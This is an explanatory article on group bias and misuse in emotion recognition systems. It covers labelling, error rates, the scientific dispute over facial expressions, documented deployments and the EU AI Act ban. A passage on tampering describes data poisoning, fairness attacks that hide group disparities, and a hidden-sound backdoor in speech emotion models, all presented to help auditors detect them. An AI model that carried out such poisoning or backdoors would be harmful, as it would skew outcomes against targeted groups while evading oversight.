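# Bias and Misuse in Emotion Recognition Systems: Finding, Measuring and Preventing Skewed or Deliberately Injected Group Associations

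## What emotion recognition systems do and how they can go wrong for a group

An emotion recognition system is software that assigns an emotion to a person based on their face, voice, text or body signals. The input may be a photograph, a phone call, a social media post or a heart-rate trace, and the output is a word such as "angry" or a number on a scale. One branch, facial expression recognition, sorts images of faces into categories such as happy, angry or neutral. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 167 studies, lists applications that include driver monitoring, pain and depression assessment, e-learning, advertising, surveillance and lie detection. Companies also use emotion recognition to track how customers feel about their products, and governments use it to track how the public feels about a policy.

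An emotion recognition system can misread anyone, but its output can also depend on the group a person seems to belong to. For example, it may label the same frown "neutral" on a person who seems to belong to one group and "angry" on a person who seems to belong to another. This dependence can arise by accident, or someone can introduce it deliberately.

### From labels to a decision

*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) describes how these systems are usually built. Developers decide what to automate and which emotions matter, gather data and have people label some of it, train a model on the labelled examples, and test it on examples held back from training.

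Most emotion recognition systems use a fixed list of emotions. The most common list comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman and has six entries: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Most face datasets add "neutral" and some add "contempt". Other systems place each person on continuous scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from deactivated to activated. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* that excitement and relaxation are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Some schemes add dominance, the sense of being in control, which helps to separate anger from fear. A system that uses scales can rate one group's voices as less pleasant than another's without ever labelling anyone "angry", so an auditor has to check scales as well as labels. A developer can use Ekman's words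 without accepting his theory that faces express these emotions in the same way everywhere. Mohammad writes that researchers have discredited or now question much of that theory.

Labelling then determines what each emotion word means in the system, and practice varies a good deal with the kind of input. For *AffectNet* (2017), a widely used dataset of faces, researchers combined emotion words with words for gender, age or ethnicity to make search phrases such as "furious young lady" and "astonished senior". They sent 1,250 such queries in six languages to three search engines and kept more than a million images in which software could find a face. Twelve hired annotators labelled about 450,000 of them. Because time and money were short, each label is a single annotator's reading of a stranger's face. The search phrases had also linked emotions to groups before annotation began.

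Voice datasets tend to use more raters. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025), in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, cut podcasts into clips of 2.75 to 11 seconds, long enough for a listener to judge and short enough that the emotion probably does not change midway. The final release holds 409 hours of speech from more than 3,641 speakers, and at least five raters judged each clip. Because most ordinary talk is emotionally flat, earlier emotion models helped to pick the clips. This sensibly saved raters' time, but it also meant that what an existing model classified as an angry voice helped to shape the data for later models. Raters also disagree about the same clip. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026), a study that trained on an earlier version of this corpus, explains that the published score is the average of the raters' scores, on scales from 1 to 7, and that a clip without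 a clear majority for one emotion is labelled "mixed". The study left out the "mixed" clips, which excluded many of the most ambiguous voices from its model's data.

In *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 100,000 text snippets in 28 languages and asked fluent speakers to mark every emotion they saw, with an intensity from 0 to 3. The labels record perceived emotion, meaning "what emotion most people think the speaker might have felt". An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators give it 1 or more and the average mark exceeds 0.5. Suppose five people read a post, and two mark anger at 1 while the others mark it at 0. The average is 0.4, so the post is not labelled angry. If one of those two had marked 2, the average would be 0.6 and the post would be labelled angry. One reader's intensity rating can therefore decide the label. A dataset has *annotation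 bias* when labellers give the same expression different labels depending on who shows it. This would happen if readers saw more anger in the same words when they thought the writer belonged to a particular group.

Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, its weights, until its outputs match the labels as closely as they can. The procedure does not distinguish signs of an emotion from other features of the person. If beards go with the label "angry" in the data, training will use beards to match the labels. The finished model gives each emotion a score. The highest score may become the label, or a score above some threshold may trigger an action, such as bringing a supervisor into a call, sounding an alert in a car, or moving a job applicant down a ranking. The held-back test examples usually come from the same collection and the same annotators as the training examples, so high accuracy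 on them shows that the model agrees with those annotators, including where they share a prejudice.

Developers increasingly skip much of this by using general multimodal models, the successors of text-only chatbots that also accept images, sound and video. These models can take a photograph or recording together with a written question about the emotion in it. Software components called encoders turn the image or sound into a form that the language model can process, and the model writes its answer piece by piece. According to Wu and colleagues, the answer may be a label, a set of scores, a choice from a list or an explanation, depending on the question. In the studies that Georgiou and colleagues reviewed, these models and the related vision-language models appear only from 2023 onwards and account for 22.2% of those from 2025 and 2026.

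When a system uses a general model, an auditor may have no emotion dataset to examine, only an enormous general one that the developer never saw. The wording of the question also becomes part of the system. Muhammad and colleagues found that the performance of language models on their English test set depended heavily on how they phrased the question. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports systematic, though sometimes modest, differences by gender when general models scored the intensity of emotion in video. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) tested language models that accept speech and found that combining speech with text often made emotion recognition more accurate, but the gap between men and women shrank for some models and grew for others.

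### Priors, and how a group can acquire one

Before a candidate speaks, an interviewer who sees a hundred candidates a month already has some idea of how often candidates turn out to be angry, which is probably not often. This is a *prior*, meaning how likely an emotion seems before considering the evidence in a particular face, voice or text. There is nothing wrong with having a prior, and nobody could interpret an ambiguous expression without one.

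Now suppose the interviewer expects anger from young men with a certain accent. A curt answer sounds hostile from one of them but nervous from anybody else. The interviewer has a *group prior*, a prior that differs with the group a person appears to belong to. Each judgement is defensible on its own, so detecting the prior would require comparing the interviewer's judgements of many similar answers from different people.

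The interviewer may have picked up this expectation over the years, from colleagues, films or a few bad meetings. Or someone who wanted these candidates rejected may have given the interviewer a briefing note that morning, warning that they tend to be aggressive. The expectation is then an *injected prior*, meaning a group prior that someone put there on purpose. The interviewer may be sincere, and the candidates experience the same thing in both cases.

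Training can give an emotion recognition system a prior that, like a person's prejudice, links a group such as young men with a particular emotion. When a face or voice is ambiguous, the system is then more likely to report anger for one group and less likely to report it for another. The size of this effect depends on how skewed the training data were and how clear the evidence is. Someone could in principle inject such a prior deliberately through the system's data, labels or weights, or through its instructions if it runs on a prompt.

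### Skewed data and unequal errors

*Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a dataset can favour or neglect a group. *Representational bias* means that a group is over- or under-represented in the dataset as a whole, as when 900 of 1,000 faces are men's. *Stereotypical bias* means that a group is over- or under-represented under one emotion label, as when a dataset has 500 men and 500 women but 80 of its 100 angry faces are men's. A developer who checks only the total number of men and women will judge the second dataset balanced. Many face datasets, including AffectNet, have stereotypical bias, with women over-represented among the happy faces and under-represented among the angry ones.

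The groups in such counts are *apparent groups*, assigned by an observer or a classifier, and a person might report a different one. Most face datasets do not record how the people in them would describe themselves. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues state that by race and gender they mean only what observers perceive in an image. This limitation is less serious when auditing a face system, because the model also works only from appearance.

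Two rates compare a system's output with the true labels, meaning the labels that annotators assigned. *Recall* is the share of people with a given true label whom the system labels correctly. If 100 women in a test set have the true label "angry" and the system calls 70 of them angry, its recall for angry women is 70%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without a given true label to whom the system assigns that label. If 200 women in the test set do not have the true label "angry" and the system calls 30 of them angry, the rate is 15%.

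Whether recall or the false positive rate matters more depends on what the system is for. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give the example of automatic pain recognition that works less well for infants from minority groups. There the harm comes from low recall, because missed pain may go untreated. In a security queue the harm comes mostly from false positives, because innocent travellers get pulled aside. An auditor needs both rates, because a group prior towards anger will tend to raise recall for angry members of the group along with the false positive rate for everyone else in it. A report that gave only recall could make the group look well served.

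### Accident, tampering and misuse

Most of the documented group differences in emotion recognition look like accidents. *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (2022) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately skewed the training data. When one gender was missing from the "angry" label, they measured a disparity of up to 29% in how well the model recognised anger. A small skew did not seem to hurt the under-represented group. They also found this kind of skew in FER+, a public dataset whose makers are not known to have intended harm. Text systems can also err because of the group a text mentions, as well as the group its writer belongs to. Mohammad cites work on systems that marked texts mentioning African Americans as more angry and texts mentioning women as more emotional.

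Tampering can deliberately produce the same gap. "Injected prior" is not a settled technical term. The closest research is on *data poisoning*, the deliberate corruption of training data to change how the trained model behaves, and *fairness attacks*, which are meant to make a model treat groups more unequally. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) treats the two together. (Its "class priors" are how common each label is overall, not what a model expects of a group.) The attacker it describes tries to widen the gap between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group while keeping overall performance nearly unchanged, so that nobody notices unless they monitor the results by group. The attack succeeded in experiments on several models and benchmark datasets, but these involved classifiers with a yes-or-no outcome and are evidence about emotion recognition only by analogy.

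*Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on emotion recognition itself, but with a different aim. Corrupted training data leave a speech model accurate on ordinary recordings but make it return an emotion of the attacker's choosing whenever a recording contains a faint hidden sound, whoever is speaking. Together with Chan and Tong's results, this makes an injected group prior in an emotion recognition system plausible, but it does not show that anyone has deployed one.

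Accidental bias and deliberate tampering are not always clearly separate. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) notes that fairness attacks operate during training, and shows that an attacker can exploit demographic biases in a finished model without access to its data or weights. An attacker can therefore use a bias that arose by accident and was never repaired. Accident and tampering still call for different work, but a gap in error rates looks much the same whatever its origin. To establish intent, an auditor also needs evidence about who supplied the data, who changed the model and when.

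An emotion recognition system can be misused even when it works as its designers intended, with equal error rates for every group, because an operator can use it against particular people. Mohammad's examples are detecting attitudes towards a government in order to persecute dissidents; charging higher insurance premiums to people whose posts suggest, accurately or not, that they have a mental health condition; and targeting advertising at people when they are emotionally vulnerable. Retraining and better data do not prevent this, and greater accuracy can make it worse, since a more accurate system finds more of the dissidents.

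An audit begins by asking what the system claims to detect and whether the intended use is lawful, because a bad answer to either question can end the audit before anyone computes an error rate. The auditor then inspects the training data and labels, measures errors for each group and looks for signs of tampering. It makes sense to decide whether to correct, restrict or stop the system only after these checks.

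## Settling what the system claims to detect

The label "angry" can mean that a person feels angry (*felt emotion*), that their face or voice shows something people associate with anger, such as a scowl (*displayed emotion*), or that an observer would think they are angry (*perceived emotion*). The auditor first records which of these the vendor claims to detect, because an output that is correct under one meaning can be wrong under another.

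### What counts as an error

Suppose a traveller scowls at a departure board because she cannot find her gate, and a system labels her "angry". The label is wrong if it is meant to describe what she feels, since she is only confused. It is roughly right if it is meant to describe her expression, although "scowling" would be more accurate. If it is meant to predict how other people see her, it is correct when seven out of ten observers say she looks angry.

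Claims to detect felt, displayed and perceived emotion each need their own standard of truth. For felt emotion, the usual standard is the person's own report, which is imperfect because people misjudge their feelings and may have reason to hide them, as a job applicant might. For displayed emotion, a trained coder can record what the face does. The Facial Action Coding System, for example, breaks an expression into the movements of particular muscles without naming an emotion. For perceived emotion, the standard is a panel's judgement, so it depends on who sits on the panel. A recall of 70% means something different under each standard, so an auditor cannot compare two vendors' figures without knowing which standard each one used.

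Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) has two examples that are easy to sort by what the system detects. In 2020, a Canon subsidiary set the doors of its Beijing office to open in response to a grin. That system detects a display, so it is correct to open for a miserable employee who grins. In 2005, emotion recognition software scored the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. Nobody can check those scores against what the sitter felt, although they look like a measurement of her state of mind. At most, someone could compare them with what visitors to the Louvre think they see.

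Most training labels record only perceived emotion, including those of AffectNet, the MSP-Podcast corpus and BRIGHTER. In laboratory datasets, researchers often tell people what to express, so the labels record what those people were trying to show. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga (2023) reviewed 26 such datasets in *Towards affective computing that works for everyone*. In the Extended Cohn-Kanade set, the most widely used collection of facial expressions, subjects performed seven expressions on instruction, and in the Berlin speech database actors spoke German sentences in various emotions. A model trained on perceived or intended emotion may still track what people feel, but its developer needs separate evidence for that.

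### The dispute over faces

Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether a face can supply such evidence. Paul Ekman's side goes back to Darwin, who thought facial expressions evolved because they helped people to communicate. *From seeing to showing* describes how Ekman concluded from cross-cultural research that people everywhere can recognise the expressions of a few basic emotions. *When You're Smiling* sets out a version of this view in which each emotion has a prototype, a core facial configuration from which an observer can detect the person's state. Real faces depart from the prototype because other processes interfere, such as deliberate suppression or *display rules*, the social norms about which feelings to show and to whom. On this view, a man who smiles at a boss he is furious with is covering up the expression that anger would otherwise produce, so his smile does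 not refute the theory.

Much of the evidence for this position comes from experiments in which people look at photographs. *What's Real?* (Barrett and Theriault, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of about 100 studies in which 22,000 participants from 20 countries labelled posed scowls as anger more often than chance would predict. The pattern is real, but it concerns perceived emotion and posed faces. Beating chance is also a low bar, since guessing among six words gives the right answer one time in six.

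The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ekman's best-known critic, thinks the brain constructs each instance of emotion to fit the situation, so anger has no standard facial expression. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett and colleagues (2019) asked whether facial movements are *reliable* signs of an emotion (do people usually make them when they feel it?) and whether they are *specific* (do people rarely make them otherwise?). They concluded that the usual expressions fall short on both counts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, the association chose five scientists from different theoretical camps for the review, and after spending two years on more than 1,000 studies, they were somewhat surprised to agree.

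Reliability and specificity correspond to the two error rates an auditor already uses. If a vendor sells a scowl detector as an anger detector, its recall for felt anger can be no higher than the reliability of scowling. InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), citing Barrett's latest work, reports that people in Western studies scowl in only about 35% of cases when they are angry. Even a flawless scowl detector would then miss roughly two angry people in three. Poor specificity adds false positives from people who scowl because they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes.

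*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), one of the main experiments on Barrett's side, used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated how strongly each scenario evoked each of 13 emotion categories, while coders recorded the actors' facial movements. Researchers then used machine learning to search for facial configurations that went with particular categories. Only fear, happiness and surprise showed moderate reliability and specificity, but anger, the label that matters most in a security queue, did not. A second group rated the photographs with and without the scenarios, and their judgements changed with the context. Because the actors were performing, the study is direct evidence about how people display emotion but only indirect evidence about what they feel.

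*The cultural evolution of emotion* (Lindquist, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) describes a far larger study by the psychologist Alan Cowen and colleagues, also published in 2021, with evidence for the other side. Cowen's team used machine learning to classify facial expressions in 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries, filmed at events such as weddings, sports competitions and protests. Sixteen patterns of facial movement, which the team had specified in advance, appeared around the world. How often they occurred varied from place to place, as did how often people were in emotional situations. This variation gets less attention, but it matters for an audit because a system whose prior suits one country will start from the wrong expectation in another.

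*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a later study from Cowen's group, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate the faces in 4,659 photographs and rate each resulting expression on 48 emotions and mental states in their own language. A neural network trained to ignore physical appearance and context found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning in the ratings. (Cowen and some of his co-authors worked at Hume AI, a company that builds emotion models.) These are meanings that people attribute to faces, so the study again concerns perception. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closest to studying felt emotion. It analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions, recorded in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional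 experiences.

The two bodies of work conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. An expression can be more common at weddings than at funerals in every country and still tell you little about what a particular guest feels. Cowen's results are about averages over thousands or millions of faces, while Barrett's objection is to inferring one person's state from one face, which is what most deployed systems do. Barrett's question is the relevant one for an audit of such a system, and I know of nothing in the large cross-cultural studies that answers it. Researchers on the evolutionary side have also conceded some points. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, some emotions, such as jealousy, envy and regret, appear to have no unique facial expression, and people show an emotion when doing so benefits them. A vendor who claims to detect envy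 in a face therefore has little support from either side.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) rejected another group's attempt to combine the two theories and called the approaches irreconcilable. Barrett and Theriault's reason is that one tradition treats "anger" as a natural type with shared features and the other treats it as a name for a varied population of events, so the two sides can interpret the same data differently.

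*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025), for example, reanalysed data from a study that had matched individual brain patterns to ratings of 34 emotion categories. With fewer built-in assumptions, the reanalysis did not reproduce the matches and found large differences between people. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025), however, interprets its results as support for Cowen's semantic space theory, which holds that emotion concepts are both distinct and graded. It reports that the internal representations of language models mix categories with continuous scales. One component, for instance, correlated with anxiety, excitement and fear together. This finding concerns how emotion concepts relate to one another, though, and a model could arrange those concepts perfectly and still misread a face.

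In November 2026 Barrett and colleagues published an analysis of machine learning studies from both camps in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. By InternetUA's account, they found that the models had reproduced the assumptions and examples their makers gave them, and so had settled nothing. For example, a classifier with six possible outputs will sort every face into one of six categories, whether or not emotions come in six kinds. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing the same varied data under several theories and considering voice, words and context.

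People also make this mistake without machines. InternetUA describes the case of Melissa Lucio, whom a Texas court sentenced to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted eyes indicated guilt. Scientific arguments against reading guilt from a face helped halt her execution in 2022, but an appeals court declined this year to overturn her conviction.

### Authors' own labels against outsiders' labels

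With text, researchers can ask the writer which emotions it expresses. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who submitted 729 of their own posts and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

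| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers from the author's own group | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers from other groups | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Precision here is the share of a labeller's choices that match the author's. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 for a perfect match. All figures are averages across the emotions. The language models scored higher because they found half of the emotions that authors had marked, while readers found fewer than a third. When a model named an emotion, it was no more likely to be right than a reader from the author's own group. Li and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. It ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

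Some of this gap comes from the long list, since a reader who ticks "annoyance" where the writer ticked "anger" is marked wrong. The models are also from 2024, and current ones may do better, although no reader can recover what a writer left out. On the other hand, the writers labelled what they thought their posts *expressed*, which is closer to what they meant to show than to what they privately felt, so the gap between a post and its writer's actual feelings may well be larger.

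The study also weakens a common defence of datasets, that the labellers agreed with one another. The language models agreed among themselves more than the human readers did, but they were still often wrong about the authors' emotions. Readers who shared the author's background did better than other readers, by a small but statistically significant margin. Giving the models the author's demographic details improved their labels slightly, but a vendor who does the same risks leading the model to apply a group prior.

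### Why the errors fall unevenly

The link between expression and feeling is weak, and weaker for some people than for others, so a system that relies on it can be biased as well as inaccurate. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga collect many reasons for this variation. Older faces lose muscle tone and gain wrinkles, and the eyebrows move less, which makes surprise and anger harder to detect. Parkinson's disease alters the melody of speech. People with depression or schizophrenia often show little emotion, although they do not always feel less. Neurodivergent people, including autistic people, may have difficulty expressing emotions in the ways a system expects. In sign languages, facial expressions carry linguistic meaning, which a system may misread as emotion.

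Facial paralysis is the clearest example of a mismatch between expression and feeling. A model trained on symmetrical smiles may score a delighted person who cannot raise one corner of the mouth as neutral or contemptuous. Social norms about showing emotion can cause the opposite error, as when a model scores a shop assistant from a culture of polite smiling as happy for an entire shift, whatever they feel.

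In an invented example, a system detects scowls without error in two groups of 1,000 travellers, each with 100 angry people. In both groups, 35% of the angry people scowl. Among the calm people, 5% scowl in the first group and 20% in the second, perhaps because age has lowered their brows or because they frown when reading signs in a foreign language. The system flags 80 people in the first group and 215 in the second, and 35 of those flagged in each group are angry. Although it makes no errors about scowls, its false positive rate as an anger detector is four times as high in the second group.

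The disparity in this example comes entirely from treating a scowl as anger, not from skewed training data or tampering. An ordinary test could miss it, because annotators who look at the same faces may make the same inference and label the scowling travellers "angry". Equal error rates against such labels show that the system reproduces observers' judgments equally well for both groups, but they don't show who was angry.

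### Putting the claim in a form that can fail

Barrett told The Verge that companies "can detect a scowl", which is not the same as detecting anger. Vendors should therefore have to name the observable feature their system detects. An auditor can test a claim such as "labels visible smiles". The parties can define a smile as raised corners of the mouth, agree on how to treat a smile on half a face, and have two trained coders mark a few hundred photographs from each group. Comparing the system's labels with the coders' gives recall and false positive rates for each group, and may show that the vendor's claim is wrong.

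An auditor has nothing to count if the claim is only that a system "detects hostility". Hostility is an attitude towards somebody, and no agreed facial movement or tone of voice marks it. Self-reports would not help much, because few people in a security queue would admit to hostility if asked. Whatever the system outputs, the vendor can reply that the hostility was there but hidden. These doubts can also matter legally, and the auditor should record them before anyone judges the intended use.

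A vendor can sometimes make the claim testable by rewriting it. For example, an auditor can test "predicts whether most of a panel of ten listeners would call this voice hostile" if the vendor says who the listeners are. This wording is much less attractive to buyers, who can now see that the product estimates listeners' opinions. If the vendor insists that the system detects what people really feel, the auditor should ask for self-reports from people in the setting where it will run, broken down by group, and treat the claim as unsupported until the vendor provides them.

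## Judging the intended use: documented misuse and legal limits

After recording what a system claims to detect, the auditor needs to find out whom the operator will watch, who will see the output and what will happen to a person the system flags. These answers can matter more than the technology. The same face-reading model could help a cinema learn which scenes bore an audience or help a warehouse decide which workers to dismiss.

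### What operators have done

The most extreme reported use comes from Xinjiang, a Chinese region home to 12 million mostly Muslim Uyghurs. In May 2021 a software engineer told the BBC that he had installed emotion-detecting cameras in police stations there, a story carried in RNZ's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* (2021). According to his account in The Daily Beast's *China Subjected Uighurs to Cruel Tests of Facial Recognition Systems*, police locked people into restraint chairs, a camera analysed their faces, and the software drew a pie chart of their emotions, with red for a negative or anxious state. The engineer said the purpose was "pre-judgement without any credible evidence". A human rights advocate who saw the material, quoted in Towson University's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* (2021), objected that the detainees were "understandably nervous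 and that's taken as an indication of guilt".

This account comes from one man, whose evidence included five photographs of detainees, according to HSToday. It reports that he spoke anonymously because he feared for his safety, and that the BBC withheld his employer's name. The Chinese embassy in London did not respond directly to the claims, but said that all ethnic groups have guaranteed political and social rights. What happened to the detainees is not publicly known.

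The European Union gave 4.5 million euros to iBorderCtrl, a project to speed up border checks, according to *EU* by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. The project combined biometrics, emotion recognition, AI-based avatars, machine learning and social media analysis, according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*. Travellers would have answered an avatar's questions on a video call before their journey while software looked for signs of lying. The consortium ran trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. The European Commission's answer to a *Parliamentary question* (2020) described the project as completed and lie detection as one of several components studied. The project conceded on its website, quoted by the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021), that such technology may put fundamental rights at risk and needs more research "before a concept goes live".

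Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued in March 2019 to see the project's ethics report, legal assessment and results. According to his *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, the court ruled in 2021 that the EU's research agency could no longer keep such documents completely secret. He appealed for fuller access and lost. Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret* reports that the judges put the companies' commercial interests ahead of the public's interest in the information. Because a vendor's validation studies may stay secret even when publicly funded, an auditor should make access to them a condition of the contract.

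The best-known case in hiring is that of HireVue, an American company that sells video interviews to employers and used algorithms to assign traits to applicants based on their facial expressions. In November 2019 the privacy organisation EPIC (2019) complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that HireVue's practices were unfair and deceptive. HireVue said its tools could measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes", while EPIC (2021) called them unproven, invasive and prone to bias. The company dropped facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports the company's explanation that analysis of applicants' language had improved so much that analysing their faces no longer added significant value. This explanation does not settle whether the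 face scores had been fair to applicants whom employers had already rejected.

The clearest legal outcome is in Hungary, where the data protection authority fined Budapest Bank EUR 650,000. Each night, software analysed the bank's recorded customer service calls, picking out keywords and estimating the speaker's emotional state. The bank used the results to decide which customers to ring back, according to DLA Piper's *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* (2022). CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* adds that it also used them to prevent complaints and rate the quality of its staff's work. The bank had not clearly told callers about this. SCL's *Hungarian data protection authority issues EUR 650,000 fine* (2022) says the authority came across the practice while investigating something else, and opened its own case in 2021.

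The authority fined the bank 250 million forints, or roughly 650,000 to 700,000 euros depending on the exchange rate. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank Stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) reports that it also ordered the bank to stop the processing unless it could limit the data properly, produce a valid impact assessment and identify a legal basis. According to a later CMS guide, the fine is still Hungary's largest under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

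Companies are still interested in collecting data on how people feel at work. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (August 2026) reported that patent records show this interest at Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, among others. Companies patent many things they never build, so these filings do not show that anyone has monitored a worker. The Japanese supermarket chain Aeon has gone further, with a system called Mr Smile that assesses its employees' smiles.

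### When the system is right

In all of these settings, people doubt that the technology works, but the philosopher Alexandra Prégent argues that the ethical risks of emotion recognition come mainly from its potential future accuracy, not its current errors. She makes this argument in the propositions that accompany *Emotional privacy* (2026), her doctoral thesis at Leiden University. She sets bias and unreliability aside to isolate the harm that would remain if the technology worked.

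One scenario in Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) involves a surgeon whom a system flags as emotionally unstable when she arrives at the hospital. Her marriage is breaking up and she is worried about one of her children. She has left these concerns at home and insists that she can operate, but her employer stops her. Even if the system is right about her distress, her employer has learned something private that may have no bearing on her work, and she has to explain her divorce before she can operate again.

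Prégent explains the general mechanism in a related book chapter, *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026). People normally treat an expression as partial evidence, weigh it against what they know of the person and stay open to correction. This gives everyone some control over how others interpret their behaviour. She calls this leeway "epistemic friction". A person who has resolved to make amends can apologise while still feeling irritated, and the apology works because the listener responds to the commitment. If a screen displays "irritation" during the apology, it may fail although it was sincere. Reassurance from a frightened parent could fail in the same way.

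Prégent wants to protect emotional privacy, roughly the ability to control how legible your feelings are to others. She admits that fully working systems may never arrive, but replies that her conclusions apply to any technology that makes feelings similarly visible. A harder objection is that people already see through one another's polite smiles. She answers that a machine's diagnosis changes the encounter, because people may defer to it over what the person says and does. I find this persuasive where the watcher has power over the watched, as an employer or a police officer does, and much less so where someone uses the software to understand other people better. Prégent accepts that it could help some people recognise emotions, or help doctors detect neurological disorders early.

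Her argument concerns everyone and does not address discrimination. A targeted group faces two further problems. First, the operator chooses where to point the system. Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, of whom 10,000 belong to a minority and live in one district, and 5% of every group is angry with the government. Police install a flawless anger detector in that district alone. It flags 500 members of the minority and none of the 4,500 angry people elsewhere. Its recall is 100% and its false positive rate is zero, so it would pass an audit based only on error rates.

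Second, a system may detect an emotion correctly while its users draw the wrong conclusion from it. A person in a restraint chair is frightened, and if the police read fear as guilt, a more accurate detector makes matters worse. A similar problem arose with human observers in American airports. Officers in the Transportation Security Administration's SPOT programme looked for signs of stress and fear in passengers, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found too little evidence that such signs identified dangerous people. Passengers with more reason to fear the authorities will tend to show more stress, and critics accused the programme of racial profiling.

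### The European ban and where it stops

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, explicitly regulates emotion recognition. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. Under Article 3(34), biometric data are personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of their face. Written words are not biometric data, so the definition excludes software that infers an employee's mood from the content of her emails. It does cover software that infers her mood from the way she types, since HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the European Commission treats keystrokes as biometric data.

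Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists emotions such as anger, shame and satisfaction, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A system that warns a tired lorry driver is therefore not emotion recognition under the Act. Detecting a smile, a frown or a raised voice is also excluded, unless the operator uses it to infer an emotion. If an auditor persuades a vendor to claim only that its product detects visible smiles, the honest wording may take the product out of the Act, but an employer who treats the absence of a smile as evidence of a bad attitude brings it back in. A vendor also cannot avoid the Act by calling an emotion an "attitude", because the Commission treats the two as equivalent.

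Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) points out that the Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no such ban. The EU's data protection authorities had wanted a far wider ban, with exceptions only for certain well-specified uses such as health and research.

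The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the ban. According to the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the guidelines, *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, "workplace" covers any physical or virtual space where people work, and extends to recruitment. HRD reports that it also covers probation periods. Education includes admissions and every level of teaching. HireVue's old product would now be illegal in the EU if it inferred applicants' emotions from their faces. Analysing only what applicants say would avoid this ban, but the Act separately classes software that evaluates job applicants as high-risk.

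There are exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission interprets both narrowly:

- The medical exception covers therapeutic uses, and only for devices that carry the CE mark required of medical devices in the EU. It does not cover general monitoring of stress or burnout.
- The safety exception covers the protection of life and health. Preventing fraud or protecting property does not qualify.
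- Under either exception the operator must show an explicit need, limit the use in time, scale and the people covered, and keep the data for that purpose alone.

Prégent's surgeon is a good test of these limits. A hospital could argue that patients' lives depend on her state of mind, but routine scanning of every surgeon at the door looks much like the stress monitoring that the Commission excludes. The hospital would therefore need evidence that such distress endangers patients and that no less intrusive check would work.

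The ban does not protect customers. A shop may use cameras to look for suspicious shoppers if it does not track its employees and has sufficient safeguards. At Budapest Bank, the ban would now apply to scoring the employee's voice but not the caller's, even when the same software analyses both on the same call. A call centre that cannot separate the two voices cannot lawfully run such a system in the EU unless an exception applies.

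The definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions, so it is unclear whether an employer may use video calls to predict who is about to resign. The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions too. It is also unclear whether the ban covers products in which emotion recognition is a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that can also report moods.

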